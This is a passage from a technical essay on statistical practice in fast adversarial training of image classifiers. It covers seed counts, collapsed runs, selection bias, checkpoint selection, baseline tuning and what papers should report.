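| Healthy runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 0.2 points | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
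|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.50 points | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 points | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.25 points | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.14 points | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.09 points | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The same calculation gives an interval from −30% to 95% for ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs. The interval makes sense only after excluding the collapsed runs.

Assuming normality is reasonable for ordinary training. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 ± 0.23% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, about as expected from a normal distribution. No run failed, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. In single-step adversarial training, healthy runs have a similar spread, but some runs also fail, which evidently doesn't happen in ordinary training.

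The last column of the table is a reason to distrust a small ± value. The best published CIFAR-10 methods in the benchmark have standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18 points over three seeds. For LIET, at 0.15, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.94. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, compared 3 seeds with 20, and on two tasks the interval was wider at 20 seeds because the first three runs had happened to agree.

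Now take the comparison behind Pan's claim to the best fast method on CIFAR-10. The guarded method scored 50.45 ± 0.20% over four runs. Welch's test divides the difference between two means by its standard error, without assuming that both methods scatter equally:

| Rival, three runs | Accuracy | Pan's lead | 95% interval for the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 0.35 points | −0.03 to 0.73 | 0.06 |
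| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 0.46 points | 0.12 to 0.80 | 0.02 |

The evidence only moderately favours Pan's method. Pan calls LIET the strongest published fast method and emphasises the 0.46-point margin over it, but NuAT scored higher than LIET on this dataset, and the lead of Pan's method over NuAT falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

Repeating a training run with nothing changed helps in judging differences this small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, treats the spread between such reruns as the noise floor for every other comparison. It found that the variation between training runs was about twice the error usually quoted. Pan's two runs with seed 0, in which the guard never acted, provide a similar check. They differed by 0.34 points under PGD-50, about as much as the lead over NuAT, although this is one observation under a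 different attack.

How many runs would settle such a question? For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each method needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a late stage of training, does this calculation with its own measured spread. It arrives at 16 seeds for a gain of five points and about a hundred for two, which implies a standard deviation of around five points. Healthy adversarial training is far steadier. With $\sigma$ at 0.2, a lead of 0.35 points needs six or seven runs per method, allowing for the small sample, and a lead of 0.1 needs about 63.

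If collapsed runs stay in the average, a collapse rate of 20% raises $\sigma$ to 17 points, and detecting the same 0.35-point difference between overall means would take about 38,000 runs of each method. Reporting collapses separately makes half a dozen runs enough again to compare accuracy among the healthy runs. Telling a collapse rate of 20% from one of 5% still takes about 75 runs per method.

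A few seeds are enough to establish a large difference. PGD training gains six points from weight averaging, which is more than 60 times the standard error of that gain even with three seeds each, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A single collapse also shows that a configuration can collapse, however few runs there were.

Matched runs can establish a cause without a significance test. Pan's two runs with different guard thresholds were identical until the first reset, so the reset must have caused any later difference between them. Because both runs used the same seed, they can't establish how often the guard would succeed with other seeds.

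### Variation that new seeds leave out

Changing the seed does not change other arbitrary choices, including the hyperparameter values and the images in the test set. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five ordinary learning tasks, including CIFAR-10, with 200 runs for each source within training. Drawing a different sample of data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights usually produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search had about as large an effect as changing the initial weights.

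Most researchers tune once and then train $k$ times with the chosen settings. The runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about the tuning, so their scores are correlated. If the average correlation is $\rho$ and each run has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of a hundred runs is about as precise as the mean of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found in practice that varying only the initial weights gave, on every task they tested, an estimate no more precise than two full repetitions of tuning and training would have given.

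Repeating the tuning a hundred times took 1,070 hours in their experiments, while tuning once and training a hundred times took 21. They therefore recommend tuning only once, but varying every other source of randomness between runs. Sharing one tuning across all runs matters especially in adversarial training, because step sizes and penalty weights have sharp thresholds. Another group tuning the same method might choose a slightly different weight and get a quite different collapse rate, and running more seeds at the original weight would not reveal that difference.

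The test set is another source of error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and a different 10,000 would give somewhat different accuracies. If two networks classify one image in ten differently, the difference between their accuracies has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Using more training seeds doesn't remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of images.

The same fact also favours small seed counts, because some of the spread between seeds may not reflect real differences between networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much networks from different seeds would differ on an unlimited supply of new images. After training to convergence, this variance was 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. Two ordinary networks that differ by half a point on the CIFAR-10 test set may therefore be almost equally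 good. After only four epochs, however, real differences remained, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for robust accuracy. Even if the result held there, it would not explain collapses, since a fall of 43 points is too large to come from the choice of test images.

### Choosing winners

Suppose that ten settings are equally good and a researcher tries each one once. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the ten runs will on average score 0.31 points above the settings' true accuracy, which is nearly as large as Pan's lead over NuAT. If the researcher reports that run, the published accuracy will include this excess. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would remove most of it, but if the researcher chose the setting by its accuracy on the test images, some of the excess may be specific to those images and remain however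 many seeds are added.

In Pan's CIFAR-100 experiment, the best penalty weights beat LIET by a mean of 0.51 points over four runs. Selection may explain some of that lead, because Pan lists test accuracy for every combination of weights tried and may have used it to choose among them. The winning combination had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, but three others with four runs each varied more. Pooling all four gives 0.23 points, which is more believable. If the four were equally good, the highest of their means would then exceed their true accuracy by about 0.12 points on average through luck. Selection might therefore account for about a quarter of the lead, but probably not all of it.

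Researchers can also select lucky seeds unintentionally. Every small change to a program effectively draws a new seed, so a researcher who keeps changes that raise the score also keeps lucky seeds. Picard points out that peer review adds another round of selection, because reviewers prefer higher scores and large computer vision conferences together receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. Scores from his own 10,000 seeds differed by up to 1.82 points, a gap that many in the field would accept as progress. He argues that many recent results are probably overstated, but doesn't claim they are merely luck.

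Collapses make selection much more powerful. For a method that collapses half the time, the best of three runs is healthy seven times out of eight. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting how good the best result would be, on average, for each number of trials $n$:

$$\sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

The sum runs over the observed scores $v$, and $P$ is the share of observed runs at or below a score. For Pan's four unguarded runs, the formula gives 29.1% for one run, 39.9% for the best of two, 45.3% for the best of three and 48.0% for the best of four. The increase shows how much of a "best of $n$" result comes from having several attempts.

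The last figure is lower than the actual best of those four runs, which scored above 50%, because the formula lets the same run be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proved that the estimate is too low on average and warned that its bootstrap intervals are poor. Drawing without repetition gives 43.5% for the best of two runs and about 50.7% for the best of three.

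Card and colleagues' larger point, that the better method can depend on the budget, still holds. In their text-classification example, a simple model did better than a neural network with fewer than ten trials and worse with more. Likewise, LIET is far better than Pan's unguarded method for someone who trains once. But for someone who trains repeatedly and keeps only the best network, the unguarded method would overtake LIET at about seven runs, if it really collapses half the time.

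*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) goes further by arguing that researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. This makes sense for someone who needs a single working network, provided that the validation test is strong enough to reject a masked one. It doesn't help someone comparing methods, because it hides the collapse rate. Bethard also considers it risky to compare methods using score distributions from runs that differ only in their seed, for much the same reason as Bouthillier and colleagues.

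Reporting maxima has distorted rankings elsewhere. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, one algorithm appeared better than another largely because its score was a maximum, while the other's was an average at the end of training. When they scored both the same way, the order reversed.

Making many comparisons also produces false winners. Testing a new method against 19 equally good rivals at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 62% of the time, if the tests were independent. The p-value for LIET stays just under 0.05 when doubled to allow for the second test against NuAT, but not when multiplied by 19. The top rival in a large table probably benefited from luck too, which slightly biases the comparison against the new method. Rankings often change between seeds because of such luck. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a paper on tools for interpreting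 the inside of neural networks, the same variant came first with all three training seeds on only 9 of 34 measures.

A sensible rule for deciding whether one method is better than another has to account for both noise and the size of the difference. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated several such rules. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a difference as large as those typically published cut false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. Their preferred rule estimates how often a run of one method beats a run of the other, and requires a rate of about 75% with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. It missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, with 5% false positives.

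That rule would give an odd result for Pan's unguarded method. Its two healthy runs beat all three of LIET's runs and its two collapsed runs lose to all three, so the rate is exactly one half, as it would be for two identical methods. The means, 29.1% and 49.99%, instead suggest that Pan's method is far worse. Listing its four scores would be more informative than either summary.

### The cost of more runs

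Researchers usually defend using three seeds by saying that more would take too much compute. Agarwal and colleagues take this argument seriously, because five runs on each of the 50-odd games in one popular benchmark need more than 1,000 days of GPU time. In *CRAX*, the average interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and further seeds added little on most tasks. Stopping at five is often reasonable for estimating the mean of healthy runs.

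For single-step training on CIFAR-10, the argument is much weaker. These totals follow from Pan and Yao's training times on one GPU:

| Runs | FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 hours | 6 hours | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| 10 | 5 hours | 20 hours | 23 hours | 79 hours |
| 20 | 11 hours | 39 hours | 45 hours | 159 hours |
| 59 | 31 hours | 115 hours | 133 hours | 468 hours |

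Ten runs of FGSM-RS can be done in an afternoon, and the 59 needed to bound its collapse rate at 5% take less than a day and a half. Picard used 83 GPU hours for 10,000 ordinary runs, which is enough time for about 157 FGSM-RS runs. Testing takes more time because AutoAttack is slow, but most collapses are visible in the validation curves that training already produces. A brief test with fifty-step PGD would catch many of the others.

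The argument is stronger for a whole benchmark. Running all 21 methods 59 times on CIFAR-10 would take about 1,020 GPU hours, or 43 days on one GPU. That is 2% of the compute Mendes and colleagues used for their grid, but a lot for a small group. Tiny-ImageNet would take several times as long, and most academic groups could not run full-size ImageNet with dozens of seeds.

Researchers could also allocate the runs they already make differently. Pan's tables list about 30 CIFAR-10 runs of the main method, split among versions with the guard, without it, and with variations of it, most with one to four seeds each. These runs helped explain the guard, but 30 runs of the final version without a collapse would have lowered the upper bound on its collapse rate from 53% to under 10%. Alternatively, 20 more runs of the unguarded version would have taken 21 hours. If half of all 24 runs had then collapsed,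 the interval for its collapse rate would have narrowed from 7–93% to 29–71%.

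## How papers report seeds, failed runs and tuning

Extra runs help readers only if the paper reports how each one ended. The table compares five papers on fast adversarial training, from the 2020 paper that introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" to three from 2026. The papers were hand-picked, so the table shows which practices exist but not how common they are.

| Paper | Runs per configuration | Value after the ± | Weights scored | Failed runs | Tuning of the baselines |
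|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 3 on CIFAR-10, 10 in one MNIST table | None in the main table, standard error in a plot, standard deviation on MNIST | Last, with early-stopped results on separate rows | Shown as 0.00% | Learning rate tuned for each method, some results quoted from older papers |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 5, or 3 in side experiments | Standard deviation | Last, with early-stopped results plotted separately | Averaged into the means | One learning-rate schedule for nearly all methods, some results quoted |
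| Pan and Yao | 3 | Standard deviation | Best on validation images | Averaged into the means, no counts | Shared settings, no account of how method-specific values were chosen |
| Pan | 4, 4 and 3 on the three datasets | Standard deviation | Best on validation images | Listed by seed, with an upper bound on the collapse rate | None, benchmark results reused |
| Teymourian and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | None in the main tables | Not stated in the main text | Visible as accuracies near zero | One published configuration per method |

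Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose five seeds because robustness can vary widely between runs at large perturbation radii, but they still averaged failed runs into the means. Outside the table, Zhao and colleagues (on backdoors) and Li and colleagues (on TRADES) count failed runs directly. With most other papers, readers have to infer failures from the mean and the spread.

### What the ± covers

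A reader working back from a reported standard deviation needs to know which of two formulas the paper used. One divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs $n$ before taking the square root, and the other divides by $n-1$. With three runs, the second gives a value 22% larger, so a difference between ± 0.15 in one paper and ± 0.18 in another may come from the formula alone.

A result for "free" adversarial training on SVHN shows how much the choice matters. At a radius of 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 43.16 ± 12.3% robust accuracy and 75.34 ± 28.4% clean accuracy over five seeds. At larger radii, the same method produced networks that gave every image the same label, which scores 18.5% on both measures. Suppose that one of the five runs at 8/255 also ended that way. The other four must then have averaged 49.3% robust and 89.6% clean accuracy. Dividing by $n$,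 the standard deviation for one failure in five is 0.4 times the gap between the failed run and the rest:

$$0.4 \times (49.3 - 18.5) = 12.3 \qquad\qquad 0.4 \times (89.6 - 18.5) = 28.4$$

Both match the published figures, so one failed run in five is very likely. The network lost its clean accuracy too, so the failure wasn't catastrophic overfitting. With the other formula, the same figures would suggest a failed run with about 21% robust and 25% clean accuracy, which would suggest that the network had learned a little.

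The ± also excludes variation from the choice of test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random test images per dataset. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with GradAlign scored 47.58 ± 0.24% across five networks, but a different 1,000 images would typically move that score by about 1.6 points. The networks were probably all tested on the same images, because separate samples would have produced a much wider spread. The choice of images affects comparisons between methods less, since an unusually hard set lowers every method's score.

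### One method, five results

Three of the papers include plain FGSM training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All the robust accuracies below are against fifty-step PGD, with ten restarts in the first four rows.

| Source | Weights scored | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Last | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Wong and colleagues | Early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Last | 85.16 ± 1.3% | 0.02 ± 0.04% |
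| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Early stopping | Not listed | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Pan and Yao | Weight averaging, best on validation images | 69.17 ± 0.95% | 42.49 ± 0.27% |

The last row gives the benchmark result, 37.28 ± 0.30% under AutoAttack. When Pan reran the method under the same protocol, the weights collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds and did not recover in about 80 more epochs of training. Without that rerun, the score would suggest a mediocre but dependable method.

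Weight averaging explains how a collapsed run can still get a respectable score. After each update, the average $\bar w$ moves slightly towards the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

After $k$ more updates, the old average's share of the new one is $0.9995^k$. An epoch in the benchmark has about 383 updates, so the share is 83% one epoch after a collapse and 38% after five. The averaged weights therefore stay close to their state before the collapse for several epochs, and checkpoint selection can pick one of those epochs. The clean accuracy of 69% suggests that this happened, since it is close to the 71% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping early and well below the 85% of networks trained to the end.

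The ± 0.30 therefore mostly measures how similar three networks were after about 20 epochs of training. They were similar because the runs collapsed at almost the same time. If one run had collapsed at epoch 20 and another at epoch 80, the same pair of safeguards would probably have produced a wider spread, even though the second run had trained four times as long before collapsing.

Testing averaged weights also requires care with batch normalisation layers. These layers, used in networks such as ResNet-18, rescale the outputs of inner layers using means and variances collected during training. Pan found that averaged weights score no better than chance with outdated statistics, and recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before each analysis of the collapse. The final method did not include this step. A paper that scores averaged weights should report how it handled these statistics,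 because a mistake in them could look like a collapse.

### What a stopping rule has to measure

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy under the training attack would select the wrong network. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked closely, FGSM accuracy doubled in the same epoch that robustness disappeared. Choosing by accuracy under a slightly stronger attack may not help either, since Pan saw accuracy under three-step PGD rise to 86% during a collapse.

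The rule used by Wong and colleagues measures accuracy under five-step PGD on one batch of 128 training images. At that sample size, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a fall to zero, but not to choose between two neighbouring epochs without such a fall. The rule also misses robust overfitting, which shows only on images outside the training set.

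Stopping rules can also harm healthy runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion selected their early-stopped models by PGD accuracy on training data. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this had opposite effects on two methods:

| Training attack | Last weights | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 22.24% |
| PGD-10 | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 30.65% |

PGD-10 training had not collapsed, and early stopping lowered its score by 2.6 points. The gap between the methods shrank from 33 points to 8. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think FGSM-RS was a weaker but usable method at this radius, even though every run of it had failed.

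The FastAT benchmark avoids most of these problems by choosing checkpoints with PGD-10 on held-out images, but even this check can fail if gradient masking is severe enough. Pan describes a collapsed checkpoint that scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on validation images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its training attack and a PGD attack pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.055. Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine, which would lower the checkpoint's score from 0.432 to 0.024 and rule it out.

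### A failed run with an excellent validation score

That correction would not have detected that Pan's unguarded method failed with seed 1. At the end of training, this network had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and a cosine of 0.854. On test images, Pan measured 25.6% accuracy under fifty-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack.

The failed network's validation score looks better than those of healthy networks. Pan's four guarded runs scored between 55.2% and 55.7% under PGD-10 on test images, and the best method in the benchmark averaged 56.7%. Multiplying accuracy by the cosine gives 0.51 for the failed network and would give 0.45 for a healthy one with 55% accuracy and a cosine of 0.82. Anyone who trained several seeds and kept the network with the best validation score could well have kept the failed one.

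Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation images and that no statistic computed on them could reveal the failure. The published numbers don't establish this, because the validation and test figures differ in two ways at once: they come from different images and from different attacks. Pan lists no PGD-10 accuracy on test images for this network. Two more measurements on the saved checkpoint would help to separate the explanations:

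- PGD-10 on test images. If accuracy is again near 59%, the images are not the problem, and ten steps are too few to break this network.
- Fifty-step PGD on validation images. If accuracy stays near 59%, the network really does treat those images differently, and the next thing to check is whether some of them entered training.

The healthy cosine counts somewhat against the first explanation, since gradient masking usually destroys it.

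Clean accuracy might have been a warning sign. It was 92.6% on test images, while none of the four guarded runs exceeded 80.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found higher clean accuracy after a collapse at 16/255, where FGSM-RS averaged 72% and healthy PGD-10 training 60%. But at 8/255 in their 30-epoch runs, the difference was small: collapsed FGSM networks averaged 85.2% and healthy FGSM-RS networks 84.3%. Unusually high clean accuracy is therefore a good reason to run AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is still worth running when clean accuracy looks ordinary.

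Pan states in a note that the two unguarded runs that succeeded match the guarded runs when checkpoint selection considers only "healthy epochs". A run that never collapsed should have only healthy epochs, so either the note is loosely worded or these two runs also had unhealthy periods. The accuracy of their final weights would show which.

### Baselines and who tuned them

A new method can appear better than its baselines because they were run with poor settings. The main table in Wong and colleagues' paper shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline, since it lists PGD training twice. Robust accuracy is 45.80% in the result quoted from Mądry and colleagues and 50.69% in Wong and colleagues' own run with a cyclic learning rate. Their FGSM-RS reaches 46.06%, which is higher than the quoted result but 4.6 points lower than their own PGD run. The quoted network had a different architecture.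 It also faced a weaker attack, which if anything should have raised its score.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% robust accuracy with two-step PGD training at 8/255, while another group had published 32.51% for three-step PGD under a weaker test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the choice of attack step size explains much of the gap. This 16-point gap between baseline results is larger than the differences between most of the fast methods in the FastAT benchmark.

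Their comparison also shows the risk of relying on quoted results. One table quotes a robust accuracy of 36.30% from the original paper on CURE, the penalty on changes in the gradient. When they added the penalty to FGSM training and tuned its weight, robust accuracy reached 47.25%, almost level with GradAlign. The two methods differ, but the quoted result makes the idea behind CURE look much weaker than it is.

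Teymourian and colleagues tested which methods work on new data without retuning, so they ran each baseline with the single best configuration from earlier work and kept SORA's settings fixed too. This is a reasonable test of convenience, but it can't show which method is best after tuning. They also searched for better settings and found none that made the baselines work well on PathMNIST without making them much worse elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how many configurations they tried for each method.

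Tuning on test images favours the tuned method. GradAlign had this advantage over FGSM-RS, which ran with its recommended step size. The advantage hardly matters at 16/255, where GradAlign reaches 29% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS reaches zero. At 8/255 GradAlign leads by 2.5 points, and some of that lead could come from how its regularisation weight was chosen.

### What checklists ask for

Existing checklists cover several of these points. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a checklist for evaluating defences against adversarial examples in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advise researchers to check that their attacks have converged, that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones, and that at least one attack doesn't use gradients. The last check is the most likely to expose gradient masking.

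Under the NeurIPS checklist, which covers submitted papers in every area of machine learning, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also includes a warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, as N-AAER's 8.74 ± 11.65% on Tiny-ImageNet does. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more computing time than the reported experiments, for example on failed or preliminary runs.

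*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) gives the most specific list of what to report about tuning: the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the rule for choosing among them and the validation score corresponding to each test score.

Plain FGSM's result of 37.28 ± 0.30% could meet nearly all of these requirements. It is based on three seeds and reported with a stated measure of spread, and the evaluation used a held-out validation set and a test that includes a gradient-free attack. The requirements don't cover how many runs collapsed or how the final weights performed, so they need some additions for adversarial training.

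### What to publish for each method

Five additions would answer most of the questions that the published averages leave open:

- The accuracy of every run. Three or four numbers fit easily in an appendix, and they would have replaced the guesswork about ELLE's 32.46 ± 25.27%.
- The number of collapsed runs, with an interval for the collapse rate and the rule used to identify a collapse. For plain FGSM, that would be three out of three, or a rate of at least 37%.
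- The accuracy of both the last and the selected checkpoint, with and without weight averaging. Plain FGSM would then show a score near zero next to its 37%.
- A short sweep on either side of the chosen setting, with several seeds at each value. A step size of 10/255 looks much less safe next to the result for 12/255.
- The number of configurations tried for each method, including the baselines, and the images used to choose among them.

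The first three require almost no extra training, only more testing and the logs that researchers already have. Pan and Yao don't report collapse counts, but they released their results, and Pan could later count collapses from the training curves without retraining any networks. AutoAttack is slow, so fifty-step PGD would be enough for the extra checkpoints, and researchers could reserve AutoAttack for the selected checkpoint and any run with suspiciously high clean accuracy.

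The sweep takes longer because three seeds at each of two neighbouring settings add six runs. These take a little over three hours for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and would take about 14 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, where a small group may only have time for one seed per setting. One seed could still reveal a nearby threshold, if the paper reports that each point is a single run.

Reporting the tuning budget is easy, but it can weaken a paper's main claim. Pan lists about 25 CIFAR-100 runs with different penalty weights for the new method, but did not retune any of the published methods. Readers can consider this unequal tuning when they judge a half-point lead, which they could not do if the paper had listed only the four winning runs.
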